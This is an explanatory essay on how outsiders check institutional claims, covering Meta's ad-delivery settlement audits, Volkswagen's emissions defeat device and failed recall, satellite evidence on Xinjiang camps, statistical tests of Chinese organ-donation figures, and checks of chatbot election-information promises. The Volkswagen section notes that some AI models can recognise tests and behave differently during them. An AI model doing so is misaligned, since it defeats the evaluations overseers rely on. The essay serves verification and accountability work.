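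Guidehouse recalculated the coverage figures, and its results differed from Meta's by 0.0% on every line. This agreement was to be expected, because both applied the same formula to the same totals, which Meta supplied for each ad, already sorted by sex and estimated race. Imana and colleagues object that Guidehouse ran no test ads and had little means of verifying the totals. Guidehouse had less access than embedded reviewers now have at some AI companies, although its requests had the backing of a court.

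Guidehouse checked more than the arithmetic. It had no data on individual users, so it created an artificial data set to test Meta's procedures for sampling the eligible audience, estimating race and adding random noise to protect privacy. In the real data, it found that some samples were smaller than Meta had requested and that the calculations left out some ad displays. It calculated that these two faults together could not have inflated coverage by as much as the margin by which Meta had passed.

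The compliance tables also lack a baseline. They show that 95.1% of the larger ads had low variance for sex, but not how many would have had low variance anyway.

Imana and colleagues filled part of that gap from outside. They inferred from public statements that Meta applies the VRS to any ad whose buyer labels it as housing, so they ran each ad twice, once with the label and once without. They used ads for products such as golf, insurance and university courses, because leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Facebook's rules. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and Meta showed it about 1,500 times on average. They tested six ads for two attributes, race and sex, and ran each test three times, for a total of 36 pairs.

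For race, variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. For sex, variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the VRS. If real housing ads behave the same way, Meta could have met much of its target for sex without doing anything, so the results for race are better evidence that the VRS works.

The researchers could not see the eligible audience's past ad views, so they estimated its make-up by averaging the audiences that the VRS delivered. This meant they measured the system partly against its own output. Their figures show convincingly that the VRS changes who sees an ad and moves the audiences of different ads towards a common mix, but only Meta's data can confirm that it is the right mix.

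They also tested the VRS on job and credit ads, an extension that Meta had announced but no court had ordered. The hair-product ad's audience was 43–44% Black when the ad was labelled as housing, 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad, and 60–65% when it had no label. This was a single ad shown to three audiences, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. Still, the system worked well only for housing ads, where Meta had a binding target.

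### What the targets left out

Imana and colleagues found several ways Meta could meet the settlement's targets without achieving their purpose. Variance is based on how many times an ad is displayed, not how many people see it, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance if the eligible audience is evenly split. Coverage is based on the number of ads, regardless of how often each is displayed. Using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that if the 19% of ads allowed to miss the 10% target for race were always the most displayed, they would account for 79% of all displays. They had no evidence that Meta chose ads this way, but recommended that the reviewer check for it.

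The settlement also did not limit how much the VRS could reduce an ad's reach or raise its cost. In the paired tests, the VRS reduced the number of people an ad reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, it narrowed the gap between the two groups while showing the ad less to both. Guidehouse would not have noticed, because Meta did not have to send it any information on costs. When the researchers split an ad's budget instead of using the VRS, they reached more people in every group for less money. Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta’s Variance Reduction System* (2025) restates their findings for the lawyers and enforcement agencies who may negotiate the next such agreement.

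### The end of the settlement term

In their January 2023 letter to the judge, the US Department of Justice and Meta said the settlement would end on June 27, 2026. The settlement requires Meta to run its Variance Reduction System (VRS), report on it and keep the old targeting options out of housing ads only until that date.

Public verification seems to have stopped well before the settlement's term ended. The US Department of Justice's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. In January 2026 the department's page for such reports, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, was still dated January 24, 2025. Five more full reporting periods followed before the term ended. Guidehouse may well have reviewed them, since the agreement required it to send its conclusions to Meta and the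 government. The court's docket showed no filings after January 2023 when the Clearinghouse recorded it in November 2025, so neither side had taken a dispute to the judge by then.

The five published reports are good evidence that Meta met its targets for 20 months, but they can't show whether Meta kept the VRS running once it was free to switch it off. The paired test could show this, at least roughly, as long as advertisers can label an ad as housing. If the label no longer affected who saw a $20 ad, Meta would probably have switched off the VRS.

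## Volkswagen's emissions recall, 2014–2015

Test ads worked on Facebook because, as far as anyone could tell, its software handled them like real ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars, however, had software that detected when a laboratory was measuring their exhaust and ran the pollution controls at full strength only then. Detecting a test and behaving differently during it is called test recognition, and some AI models can do it too. In December 2014, after US regulators had asked why the cars polluted so much more on the road than in the laboratory, Volkswagen began a recall that it said would fix a technical fault. California's regulator tested the repair and found that it had not solved the problem.

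### Three cars and five routes

To sell a car model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and to sell it in California it also needs one from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The main evidence is a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers (a dynamometer) while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments analyse the exhaust. The standard for Volkswagen's diesels allowed 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog. No US rule required anyone to check such cars' emissions on the road.

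European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average four to seven times as much NOx as Europe's limits allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how well diesel pollution controls worked in America. It was not looking for fraud. CAFEE (2019), the university's engine emissions centre, put the award at about $69,000 and wrote that "serendipity played a major role" in what followed.

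*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes road tests of three diesel cars. The team rented two and got the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer had selected or prepared them. They used a portable gas analyser to sample each car's exhaust as it drove five routes: a Los Angeles highway, a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres, and the downtowns of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. CARB tested two of the cars in its own laboratory. The report calls the cars A, B and C, but ICCT later identified them in a history of US emissions enforcement.

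| Car | Method of removing NOx | NOx in CARB's laboratory | NOx on the five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap that stores NOx | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea sprayed into the exhaust | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea sprayed into the exhaust | No test | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

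The laboratory results made the road results hard to explain away. They showed that the two Volkswagens were in working order, and the team also used the laboratory's instruments to check the portable analyser. Cold engines could not be the cause, because the road tests started with warm engines, which normally emit less. The equipment and passengers made the Volkswagens about 150 to 180 kilograms heavier than the weight assumed in the laboratory test, but that is only about a tenth of a car's weight. The driving was not always unusual either, since the downtown Los Angeles route follows, with small changes, the streets on which engineers had based the official test schedule.

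Even so, a high reading on the road did not prove cheating. Urea systems can work poorly in slow traffic, when the exhaust is too cool, and the BMW also exceeded the limit on the mountain road. The team drove the Passat a further 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below the limit on flat highway under cruise control. The Jetta's emissions were 19% to 97% higher on drives when its soot filter was cleaning itself, which the team attributed to a side effect on the NOx trap. That plausibly explains some of the variation, but the effect was far too small to account for a factor of 15. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars.

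### How the software recognised a test

The Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* gives the fullest account of the software. Under the agreement, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and using false statements to import cars, and accepted the statement of facts as true.

Regulators publish the speed schedules they use in laboratory tests. The main one lasts 31 minutes and includes 23 stops. Volkswagen's software recognised these schedules from how the car was moving. When it found a match, it put the car into what engineers called "dyno mode", in which the car met the NOx limit. At other times the car ran in "street mode". According to ICCT, in street mode the software recirculated less exhaust gas through the engine and changed the timing of the fuel injection. It also cleaned the trap less often in cars with a NOx trap, and injected less urea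 in cars with a urea system. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the resulting emissions at up to 40 times the limit. US law calls such software a "defeat device" and bans it.

Volkswagen cheated because its engineers could not design a diesel that met the limits introduced in 2007 and would also sell well. The larger 3.0-litre engines, which its subsidiary Audi developed, used less urea on the road than full compliance required. This allowed a smaller urea tank, which left more luggage space and let owners drive further between services.

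In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that some cars were staying in dyno mode on ordinary roads, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when the software detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a second signal, the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers keep turning the wheel on a road but don't need to on a dynamometer.

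A supervisor approved the steering-wheel feature in April 2013. Volkswagen installed it in new cars and, "in or around 2014", added it to existing ones through an update. Employees falsely told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars. The statement of facts does not identify this update as the December recall. If it was, the recall installed a more precise defeat device in cars that owners had brought in for repair.

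The West Virginia team's road tests used a gas analyser, which measures what leaves the exhaust pipe. The team could therefore document two very different levels of pollution, but not the software's logic, the reason for it, or who had ordered it. According to the Department of Justice, engineers objected to the defeat device in 2006, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. Evidence of that kind exists only in a company's files and its employees' memories, and it can disappear. In 2015, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

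### The recall and the retest

Volkswagen employees learned of the road results around March 2014 and set up a task force to handle regulators' questions. Supervisors decided to conceal the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. On October 1, 2014, employees gave CARB several false explanations, including driving patterns and technical problems. In December the company began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars in the United States, nearly 50,000 of them in California. It said new software for the engine's computer would fix the fault.

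According to ICCT's history, CARB began its own tests of the repair on May 6, 2015, using a 2012 model with a urea system. It tested the car on the standard laboratory schedules and on the road with portable equipment. The car exceeded the NOx limit on some of the laboratory schedules. On the road, the new software had reduced emissions "to some extent", but they remained significantly higher than CARB expected.

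CARB then returned to the laboratory and ran the second phase of the official test repeatedly. This kept the conditions controlled but departed from the published sequence, so the software was probably less able to recognise the test. The update had increased the dose of urea when the engine started, but NOx kept rising as the cycle went on. A cold catalyst could not explain the rise, because the catalyst that works with the urea was hot enough to function.

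Under the four senses of a claimed change, Volkswagen had announced and implemented a repair, but the repair was not effective. A regulator that counted updated cars would have recorded steady progress. A simple comparison of emissions before and after the repair would also have favoured the company, because emissions had fallen. CARB caught the failure because it compared the repaired car's emissions with the level a working system should reach, and because it also used tests that Volkswagen could not predict.

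On July 8 CARB shared its results with Volkswagen and the EPA. None of the company's technical explanations could account for the results. The agencies said they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until it explained the emissions and assured them that the new models did not have the same problem.

On August 18 Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting with CARB that would continue the concealment. At the meeting, one employee disobeyed instructions and told the agency that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer than on the road. On September 3 a supervisor formally admitted to CARB and the EPA that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, but falsely implied that he had not known about it before. The agencies made their allegations public on September 18 in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

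### What the NGO and the regulator each contributed

ICCT tested diesel cars, which neither regulator had chosen for its own compliance tests because they made up less than 1% of the US car market. As an NGO with a research question about diesel technology, ICCT had a reason to test them anyway, and a small budget was enough. But it could not make Volkswagen answer questions, and Volkswagen could have dismissed a study of three cars as too small to be meaningful.

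CARB could demand an explanation, test the answer and stop the company from selling new models. It had been involved from the start, as its laboratory supplied the clean results that made the road results so striking. CAFEE credits ICCT with initiating the work, the university with investigating, and CARB with having "carried the torch". Almost 16 months passed between the date of the university's report and Volkswagen's admission in September.

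CARB's power to withhold approval did not guarantee an honest answer from Audi. In January 2015 CARB refused to certify the 2016 cars with 3.0-litre engines until Audi confirmed that they did not share the smaller engines' problem. Audi employees gave that assurance in a presentation on March 24, and CARB approved the cars the next day, although they too contained a defeat device. CARB had also threatened to withhold approval over the smaller engines, but for the 3.0-litre cars it accepted Audi's word when it could have run a test.

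CARB went back to those engines after the September admission. In a letter to Volkswagen dated November 2, CARB (2015) described adding new screening tests to the standard ones and running them on a 2016 Audi A6 and a 2014 Volkswagen Touareg. The EPA accused the company of a second violation the same day. Volkswagen replied that it had installed no software in the larger engines "to alter emissions characteristics in a forbidden manner". On November 19, Audi told the EPA about three undisclosed control functions and conceded that one met the legal definition of a defeat device. In all, Volkswagen had put defeat-device software into about 585,000 cars sold in the United States.

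The regulators also changed how they test other companies. In September 2015 CARB told carmakers that it would test modern diesel cars with enhanced procedures, which according to ICCT could include road tests and special driving cycles. The EPA announced that it might test any vehicle under any conditions a driver could reasonably expect to meet. A carmaker can still program a car to recognise the published test schedule, but it can no longer assume that the regulator will use only that schedule.

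Regulators examined Volkswagen's later repairs more closely than the first. In January 2016 CARB rejected the company's recall plan for its 2.0-litre cars (*Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*). CARB and the EPA eventually accepted a modification for the 2015 models that required software changes, a second NOx sensor and a new or replacement catalyst. CARB expected it to remove 80% to 90% of the excess emissions, so a car that had been emitting 20 times the limit would still emit about three to five times the limit. Owners who did not want the modification could sell their cars back to Volkswagen.

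## Two Chinese government claims checked without access: detention camps and organ transplants

Foreign investigators checked two claims by Chinese officials, one about detention camps and one about organ transplants, without the kind of access that let CARB test a repaired Volkswagen in its own laboratory. They could not inspect the camps or see the transplant records, so they used satellite images, public documents, interviews and figures the government had released.

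The first claim concerned camps in Xinjiang, in the far west of China, where the authorities held large numbers of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities from 2017. Officials called the camps "vocational education and training centres". In December 2019 the regional governor, Shohrat Zakir, announced that all of the "trainees" had "completed their studies" and "returned to society", according to The China Project's *380 detention camps identified in Xinjiang, showing continued mass incarceration* (2020). He called foreign reports of one or two million detainees fabricated but gave no figure of his own, according to an Associated Press story on the Indian news site Udayavani.

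A person who went from a camp to a prison might have "completed" the studies but had not returned to society. The claim also covered only people the government counted as trainees, so finding a prison in use would not by itself disprove it.

### Finding the camps

Reporters could hardly check the claim on the ground. Alison Killing, an architect who investigated the camps for BuzzFeed News, had no Chinese visa. In an account for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, she wrote that even reporters based in China faced restricted movement and constant surveillance, and that their sources risked being sent to the camps.

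The BuzzFeed team started instead from a Chinese map. Its method article, Pulitzer Center's *Blanked-Out Spots on China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* (2020), describes how the reporters viewed a known camp in 2018 on Baidu Maps, a service much like Google Maps. At one zoom level, plain light grey tiles covered the site, but they disappeared when the reporters zoomed in further. Tiles that fail to load on Baidu are darker and have a watermark, so the masking seemed deliberate. The reporters then looked at six known camps and found blank tiles over five. A visitor had reported that the sixth was closed, which might have explained the exception, but the team later found that the masking did not extend to city centres. Baidu did not answer the reporters' questions.

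Xinjiang had five million masked tiles, which also covered military bases, power plants, mines and some factories, so a blank tile alone didn't show that a camp was there. The reporters narrowed the search to about 50,000 places near towns and main roads, because a camp needs building materials, staff, water and electricity. After sorting through 10,000 of these, mostly in the Uyghur heartland of Kashgar, they knew what the compounds looked like and where the authorities tended to build them. They checked each place against recent images from other providers. One provider, Planet Labs, took new pictures of some areas that nobody had photographed in high resolution since 2006.

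The team identified 428 sites that looked like prisons or detention centres. It judged that 315 were in use as part of the current campaign, 39 had probably closed and 11 had definitely closed. The other 63 were older prisons.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, used a different method to compile its own list. Its researcher Nathan Ruser compared night-time images from early 2017 with later ones to find places that were newly lit. The researchers then examined those places in daytime images, and used construction tenders and earlier reports. They sorted the sites into four tiers, from low-security re-education camps up to prisons, by visible security features such as walls, watchtowers and barbed wire. The Strategist's *Uncovering China's Muslim gulag* (2020), ASPI's own summary, reports more than 380 suspected sites.

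### Some camps loosened while prisons grew

ASPI published its findings in September 2020, nine months after Zakir's announcement. It found new construction or expansion between July 2019 and July 2020 at 61 or more sites, about half of them higher-security. At least 70 sites had lost internal fences or perimeter walls, including eight that seemed to have shut down. Nine-tenths of the 70 were lower-security.

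Only some of the 61 sites are evidence against the claim, because the count begins five months before Zakir made it. At least 14 sites were still under construction in 2020, which is clearly after the announcement. One large camp in Kashgar was finished in January 2020, with 13 five-storey residential buildings behind a 14-metre wall, according to The Strategist. It is hard to see why a government that had just released everyone would need this camp, unless it was for a different group of people.

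Construction shows what the authorities were preparing for, but not whether a finished site was in use. Robinson and Mann (2021), in *Have Any of Xinjiang's Detention Facilities Closed?*, tried to find out for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They measured the monthly night-time light over ASPI's 380 sites from 2014 to May 2020 and sorted the sites into four patterns:

| Light over the site | Sites | What Robinson and Mann concluded |
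|---|---|---|
| Kept growing | 170 | Active |
| Stable or cyclical | 53 | Active, because ASPI had identified them as such |
| Grew, then partly declined | 106 | Active in some form |
| Grew, then fell to about its old level | 51 | Possibly closed |

For the 51 sites in the last row, they studied nearly 400 daytime images, looking for demolished buildings, empty car parks and uncleared snow on paths. They found evidence of closure at only 11 of these sites, or 3% of the overall total. At one of the other 40, an image from May 2020 showed three queues of people in the courtyard.

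That 3% probably understates how much had closed. Where the images were inconclusive, Robinson and Mann assumed that a site that had once operated still did. Light also cannot show whether a camp is still operating or has become a school. The 380 sites include prisons and pre-trial detention centres, which Zakir had never said were empty.

Amnesty International's *The debate around the evolution of the internment camp system* describes a sample that fits the claim more closely. In May 2021, Amnesty examined images of 29 sites it had identified from former detainees' descriptions of the camps where they were held. Nearly all the sites had lost their security features between 2018 and 2020 and were probably no longer camps. They included every school or government building in the sample that the authorities had converted into a camp in 2017. A checker who visited only those buildings might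 well have concluded that Zakir was telling the truth.

The mixed result suggests displacement, in which a practice stops where people are looking and continues in another place or form. An AI company could likewise stop a practice in one product and continue it in another. According to the Pulitzer Center article, several converted camps lost their fences and watchtowers around the time a larger, more secure compound was completed nearby. Robinson and Mann (2021), in *Explaining Variation in the Growth and Decline of Detention Facilities across Xinjiang*, found that light over re-education centres declined more often than light over prisons, and that an unusually high share of prisons were still growing brighter in 2019 and 2020.

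Displacement fits the evidence, but the authorities might instead have released most of the people in the camps and built prisons for others. Amnesty International concluded that nobody outside knew whether the old camps had closed because there were fewer detainees, because newer buildings had replaced the camps, or for both reasons.

### What the images could not show

Satellite images can show a compound's walls, but not the people inside or the legal grounds for holding them. Amnesty International could not establish whether many of the new compounds were prisons, camps or a mixture, or whether the people in them had been through a court. Even experts using the same list disagreed about how to tell a detention centre from a prison in an image, which led Robinson and Mann to change some of ASPI's tiers.

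Government documents provided some of the evidence that images alone could not. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, collected tenders for re-education sites. One from June 2017, for a "legal system training school" in Maralbeshi County, called for four watchtowers, fences, security nets and security doors. The tender is good evidence of what the building was for.

Official crime statistics give some evidence of where the detainees went. Courts in Xinjiang sentenced 230,000 people to prison or other punishments in 2017 and 2018 combined, a record for the region by a wide margin, and prosecutors indicted another 96,596 in 2019, according to New York Times reporting cited by The China Project. These totals don't show how many of the accused had come from a camp.

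Testimony supplies that link for individuals. The Associated Press interviewed dozens of former detainees and relatives. According to the story on Udayavani, their accounts indicate that secret trials had sent many people from the camps to high-security prisons, for reasons such as having contacts abroad or too many children. The authorities had moved others, often women or the elderly, to a form of house arrest or to forced labour in factories. These people had left the camps, but few readers of Zakir's statement would have taken "returned to society" to mean prison, house arrest or forced labour. The interviews can't show how common each outcome was. The evidence as a whole strongly suggests that the claim was false about what happened to the people, although many of the original camps did close.

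### China's reply

The Chinese government rejected the research entirely. On the day ASPI's findings came out, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin said, "There was never any 'detention camp' in Xinjiang" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on September 24, 2020*, 2020). Wang also said that ASPI had long taken money from the US government and arms dealers, and questioned its academic integrity.

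ASPI's funding is a good reason to check its work, and others can do so because ASPI published the coordinates of the sites it identified. But not all the other checks were independent of ASPI. RAND started from ASPI's list, and its study, *What Can Nighttime Lighting Tell Us About China's Uyghur Detention Facilities?*, was part of a partnership with a US intelligence agency. BuzzFeed started from Baidu's blank tiles, though it credited Ruser's early advice. Amnesty's sample came from former detainees, so its partial agreement with ASPI is stronger evidence.

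Officials also attacked the method. In November 2020 a Xinjiang spokesperson, Eljan Anayt, accused ASPI of treating any building with an outer wall as a detention centre. *Xinjiang offers real-site photos to debunk satellite images 'evidence' of 'detention centers'* (2020), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gave the coordinates of a nursing home, two schools and a logistics park that ASPI had supposedly mistaken for detention centres. Ruser called the rebuttal "straight-up lies" (Lew, *Australian researcher hits back at Chinese tabloid over Xinjiang report*).

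Outsiders can partly check one of the four. The newspaper placed the nursing home in Markit County at 38.8367° north, 77.7056° east. shahit.biz's *A review of pre-trial detention centers in Xinjiang*, a later survey by people who document the detentions, places the county's current pre-trial detention centre at 38.83655° north, 77.70617° east, about 50 metres away. Either one side has mislabelled the site, or the county built a nursing home beside a detention centre. A photograph of a nursing home can't show which is true unless it also shows where it was taken.

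In April 2021 another regional spokesperson, Xu Guixiang, went further and said that 343 of the 380 sites were ordinary schools, offices, hospitals, homes or shops. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, rated this false in *China Falsely Attacks Aussie Think Tank Documenting Uyghur Persecution*. Even if true, the statement would not show that the sites had never been camps. The authorities had converted many schools into camps, so a building that was a school in 2021 could have been a camp in 2018. Low-security camps are the easiest to confuse with civilian buildings, and ASPI acknowledges that they can look like schools or hospitals.

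By then ASPI had added 11 sites to its list and removed six, four because they were duplicates and two because it no longer believed they were working as detention centres. Outside verification remained difficult. China's foreign ministry called the UN human rights office's August 2022 assessment of Xinjiang "a patchwork of disinformation" (USC US-China Institute, *China's response to UN report on human rights in Xinjiang*, 2022). shahit.biz, whose entries run to 2024, identified 199 pre-trial detention centres and judged that about two-thirds were still operating.

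### A claim about organ donors

For decades Chinese hospitals transplanted organs from executed prisoners, which officials first publicly admitted in 2005. Of about 120,000 transplants between 1977 and 2009, officials acknowledged only 130 as voluntary. In 2010 the government began building a system for voluntary donation by patients who die in hospital. On December 3, 2014, Huang Jiefu, a former deputy health minister who led the reform, announced that hospitals would use only voluntarily donated organs from January 1, 2015.

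This claim also depended on who counted as a volunteer. *Historical development and current status of organ procurement from death-row prisoners* describes what journalists called an "open back door", through which prisoners on death row could still qualify. In January 2015 Huang told Chinese media that prisoners who wished to donate should be encouraged. In November he told The New York Times that he had meant this only "philosophically".

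Outsiders could not trace an organ back to its donor, so Robertson, Hinde and Lavee (2019) tested the official statistics instead in *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data casts doubt on the credibility*. The same method could also be tried on the safety figures that AI developers publish about themselves. China keeps its national transplant database closed, but officials had presented annual totals from it at conferences at the Vatican in 2017 and in Madrid in 2018. According to these totals, deceased donors rose from 34 in 2010 to 5,146 in 2017.

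### The curve test

The researchers found that the donor figures lay very close to a quadratic curve, *y = ax² + bx + c*, where *x* is the number of years since 2010. The table compares the official figures with values calculated from the curve they fitted to the first seven years (*a* = 128.2, *b* = −102.3, *c* = 68.1) and from a simpler one they adopted later, *y = 108x²*.

| Year | Official donors | First curve | Simpler curve |
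|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 34 | 68 | 0 |
| 2011 | 132 | 94 | 108 |
| 2012 | 433 | 376 | 432 |
| 2013 | 849 | 915 | 972 |
| 2014 | 1,702 | 1,710 | 1,728 |
| 2015 | 2,766 | 2,762 | 2,700 |
| 2016 | 4,080 | 4,070 | 3,888 |
| 2017 | 5,146 | 5,634 | 5,292 |
| 2018 | 6,316 | 7,455 | 6,912 |

From 2014 to 2016, the first curve is within about 10 donors of the reported figure each year. Real donations depend on fatal injuries, families' consent, the patient's blood type and health, and the work of doctors at 173 hospitals, many of whom were still learning the system. Donations can grow quickly under these conditions, but there is no obvious reason for them to follow a simple formula. Someone making up plausible growth figures could easily use such a formula to calculate them.

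The usual measure of fit is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between the figures and the curve) ÷ (sum of squared gaps between the figures and their average)

A value of 1 means every figure lies exactly on the curve. For donors from 2010 to 2016, the first sum is about 10,000 and the second about 14 million, so R² is 0.9993. It is 0.9995 for transplanted kidneys and 0.9989 for transplanted livers. Robertson and colleagues ran the same test on 50 other countries. The closest fit among them was 1.3% short of perfect, compared with 0.11% for the worst of the three Chinese series.

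This comparison is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because R² tends to be high for any series that grows enormously, which makes the second sum huge. In a country where donations stay around the same level, there is little growth for the curve to fit, so ordinary ups and downs produce a low R². The researchers also compared the average squared error, and China stood out on that measure too.

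The researchers had already drafted their paper when the 2017 figure arrived, so they could test their theory on new data. They considered the result a strong confirmation. With 2017 included, the *b* and *c* terms became almost useless, and a simpler curve without them fitted the whole series nearly as well (R² = 0.9969). The official figure of 5,146 was also very close to 5,160, the value that would have made those terms least useful.

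But the first curve, extended by a year, predicts about 5,630 donors for 2017, nearly 500 more than the official total. The researchers adopted the simpler formula only after seeing the new figure, so its fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been. In 2018 the official total was almost 600 below the simpler curve, though R² remained high at 0.9938. The close fit is a good reason to suspect the figures, especially those up to 2016, but it alone doesn't prove that anyone invented them.

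### Twenty-one organs from each donor

A second set of figures makes the case considerably stronger. The Red Cross Society of China, which is supposed to witness every donation, published running totals of donors and transplanted organs on its website. Each update replaced the last, so visitors could not see earlier totals. Robertson and colleagues saved the updates from April 2014 to October 2017 and assembled them into a series.

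Between March 10 and March 20, 2016, the running totals rose by 30 donors and 640 organs, or about 21 organs per donor, which is medically impossible. A single typing error can't explain this increase, because the later totals all built on the same numbers. In the last week of 2016, the organ total fell by 34 while the donor total rose by 93. During 25 days in late 2015, the reported donation rate jumped from about six donors a day to 26.

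All three oddities had the same effect. Over the preceding months, the average number of organs per donor since 2010 had drifted away from 2.75, and each strange update brought it back:

| Update | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 2.83 | 2.75 |
| March 2016 | 2.67 | 2.75 |
| December 2016 | 2.79 | 2.76, then 2.75 |

The researchers dismissed late paperwork as an explanation for two of these jumps because the rules required hospitals to allocate every organ through the national system. That argument is not very strong, since hospitals can break rules. Late paperwork might explain one jump, but it is much harder to explain why three separate batches of it would each restore the same ratio. Someone adjusting the totals to match a target would produce this pattern.

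The two national data sets also did not match. Both listed 9,996 donors by the end of 2016, but the Red Cross counted 11,620 organs transplanted that year, while the national database recorded 10,481 kidneys and livers. Hearts and lungs account for 584 of the difference, which leaves 555 organs unexplained. Pancreas transplants could hardly account for these, because Chinese surgeons had performed only about 200 between 1989 and 2011.

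The researchers also compared Red Cross figures in five provinces with the activity local hospitals reported, and found further contradictions and implausible ratios. They chose those provinces partly because their numbers already looked odd, so the result can't show how common such problems were across China. Elsewhere the figures sometimes agreed. In Jilin Province, the Red Cross reported 183 donors by March 2016, broadly in line with the roughly 220 that hospitals reported by October.

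### Where the organs came from

Chinese officials say that donation is voluntary and traceable, and they deny allegations that hospitals have taken organs from detained Uyghurs or followers of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. In July 2017, according to Chinese media, the World Health Organization, The Transplantation Society and two other international bodies wrote to Huang that China's system was "ethically proper". Robertson and colleagues object that these bodies relied on pre-arranged visits to a few hospitals. A later review, *The general public new views on deceased organ donation in China*, credits the reform with ensuring "fairness, impartiality, and transparency", but reports that the public's willingness to donate remained low. General assurances like these don't explain how 30 people could have supplied 640 organs.

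The official figures look at least partly invented, but that doesn't show that the donors were prisoners. Officials might have exaggerated a real but smaller voluntary programme, in which case hospitals performed fewer transplants than they reported. Or the transplants might have happened, with organs from prisoners recorded as volunteers.

Robertson and colleagues believe that China mixes voluntary and involuntary donation, but they base this on other evidence, including cases in which surgeons appear to have recorded prisoners as voluntary donors. They also found convincing signs of real donation. One hospital in Wuhan appointed a full-time transplant coordinator and reported an increase from 98 donors in 2013 to 176 in 2015. The researchers could not determine the share of organs from each source, or even the total number of transplants.

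Verifying that each donor consented would require individual records and a way to confirm them with families, because even a perfectly accurate count of donors does not show consent. Of the 12 official transplant data sets the researchers identified, nine were closed to the public, and they had to piece together the other three by hand.

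## Chatbot makers' promises on voting information, 2024–2026

A promise about how a chatbot answers voting questions should be among the easiest to check, because anyone can ask it where to vote. On January 15, 2024, ahead of that November's US presidential election, OpenAI (2024) announced that ChatGPT would direct users to CanIVote.org when they asked "certain procedural election related questions", such as where to vote. The site belongs to the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run elections in most states. OpenAI gave no start date. In mid-February, Anthropic announced a trial in which voting questions to its Claude chatbot would trigger a pop-up linking to TurboVote, a voter guide from the non-profit Democracy Works. Anthropic said the trial would start in "the next few weeks".

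### Six questions in the public apps

In March 2024 the non-profit outlet Proof News put six voting questions to the free versions of four chatbots. Julia Angwin, who had been editor-in-chief of The Markup during its Facebook investigation, led the outlet. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that ChatGPT never mentioned CanIVote.org, even in reply to "Where do I vote?", which was almost exactly OpenAI's example. Claude never mentioned TurboVote. Meta's chatbot linked to a federal government page every time, and Google's Gemini consistently suggested a Google search, as Meta and Google had said they would.

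Proof News had sent the companies these same questions a month earlier, as examples that had produced wrong answers. The two failures are more striking because OpenAI and Anthropic knew what a tester might ask. The advance notice also makes the two passes slightly weaker evidence of a broader change, since a company can correct its answers to the questions it has seen without fixing the others.

Six questions that produce no referral can show that ChatGPT did not give one routinely, but not that it never did. Six misses in a row would occur about once in 64 attempts if ChatGPT had been adding the link to half of all voting questions, independently each time, but more than half the time if it had been adding the link to one in ten. OpenAI's word "certain" also made it unclear which questions the promise covered. "Where can I vote in 19121?" (a Philadelphia postcode) clearly falls within it,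 but "Can I vote in Texas if I'm a felon?" may not.

The missing start dates were a bigger problem. An Anthropic spokesperson, Sally Aldous, told Proof News that "a couple of bugs" had delayed the feature. She was conceding that the pop-up was not working, but not that Anthropic had broken a promise, because "the next few weeks" after mid-February could easily run to the end of March. The headline was somewhat premature about Anthropic. It was fairer to OpenAI, which had made its announcement about two months earlier and did not respond to the findings. Still, a company that has set no date can keep answering "not yet" until the polls close. The delay mattered because, as Burke (2024) pointed out in *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’*, 15 states and one territory were due to hold presidential nominating contests on Super Tuesday in early March.

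### The larger study and Meta's objection

The six questions came from a bigger project by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On January 25, 2024, it gathered about 40 election officials, researchers and journalists at Columbia University. In teams of two to six, they rated 130 answers, one from each of five models to each of 26 questions that a voter might ask. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that team majorities rated 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. Meta's Llama 2 described a "Vote by Text" service in California that does not exist. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with 19% of its answers rated inaccurate, but none of its answers mentioned CanIVote.org, although OpenAI had made its promise ten days earlier.

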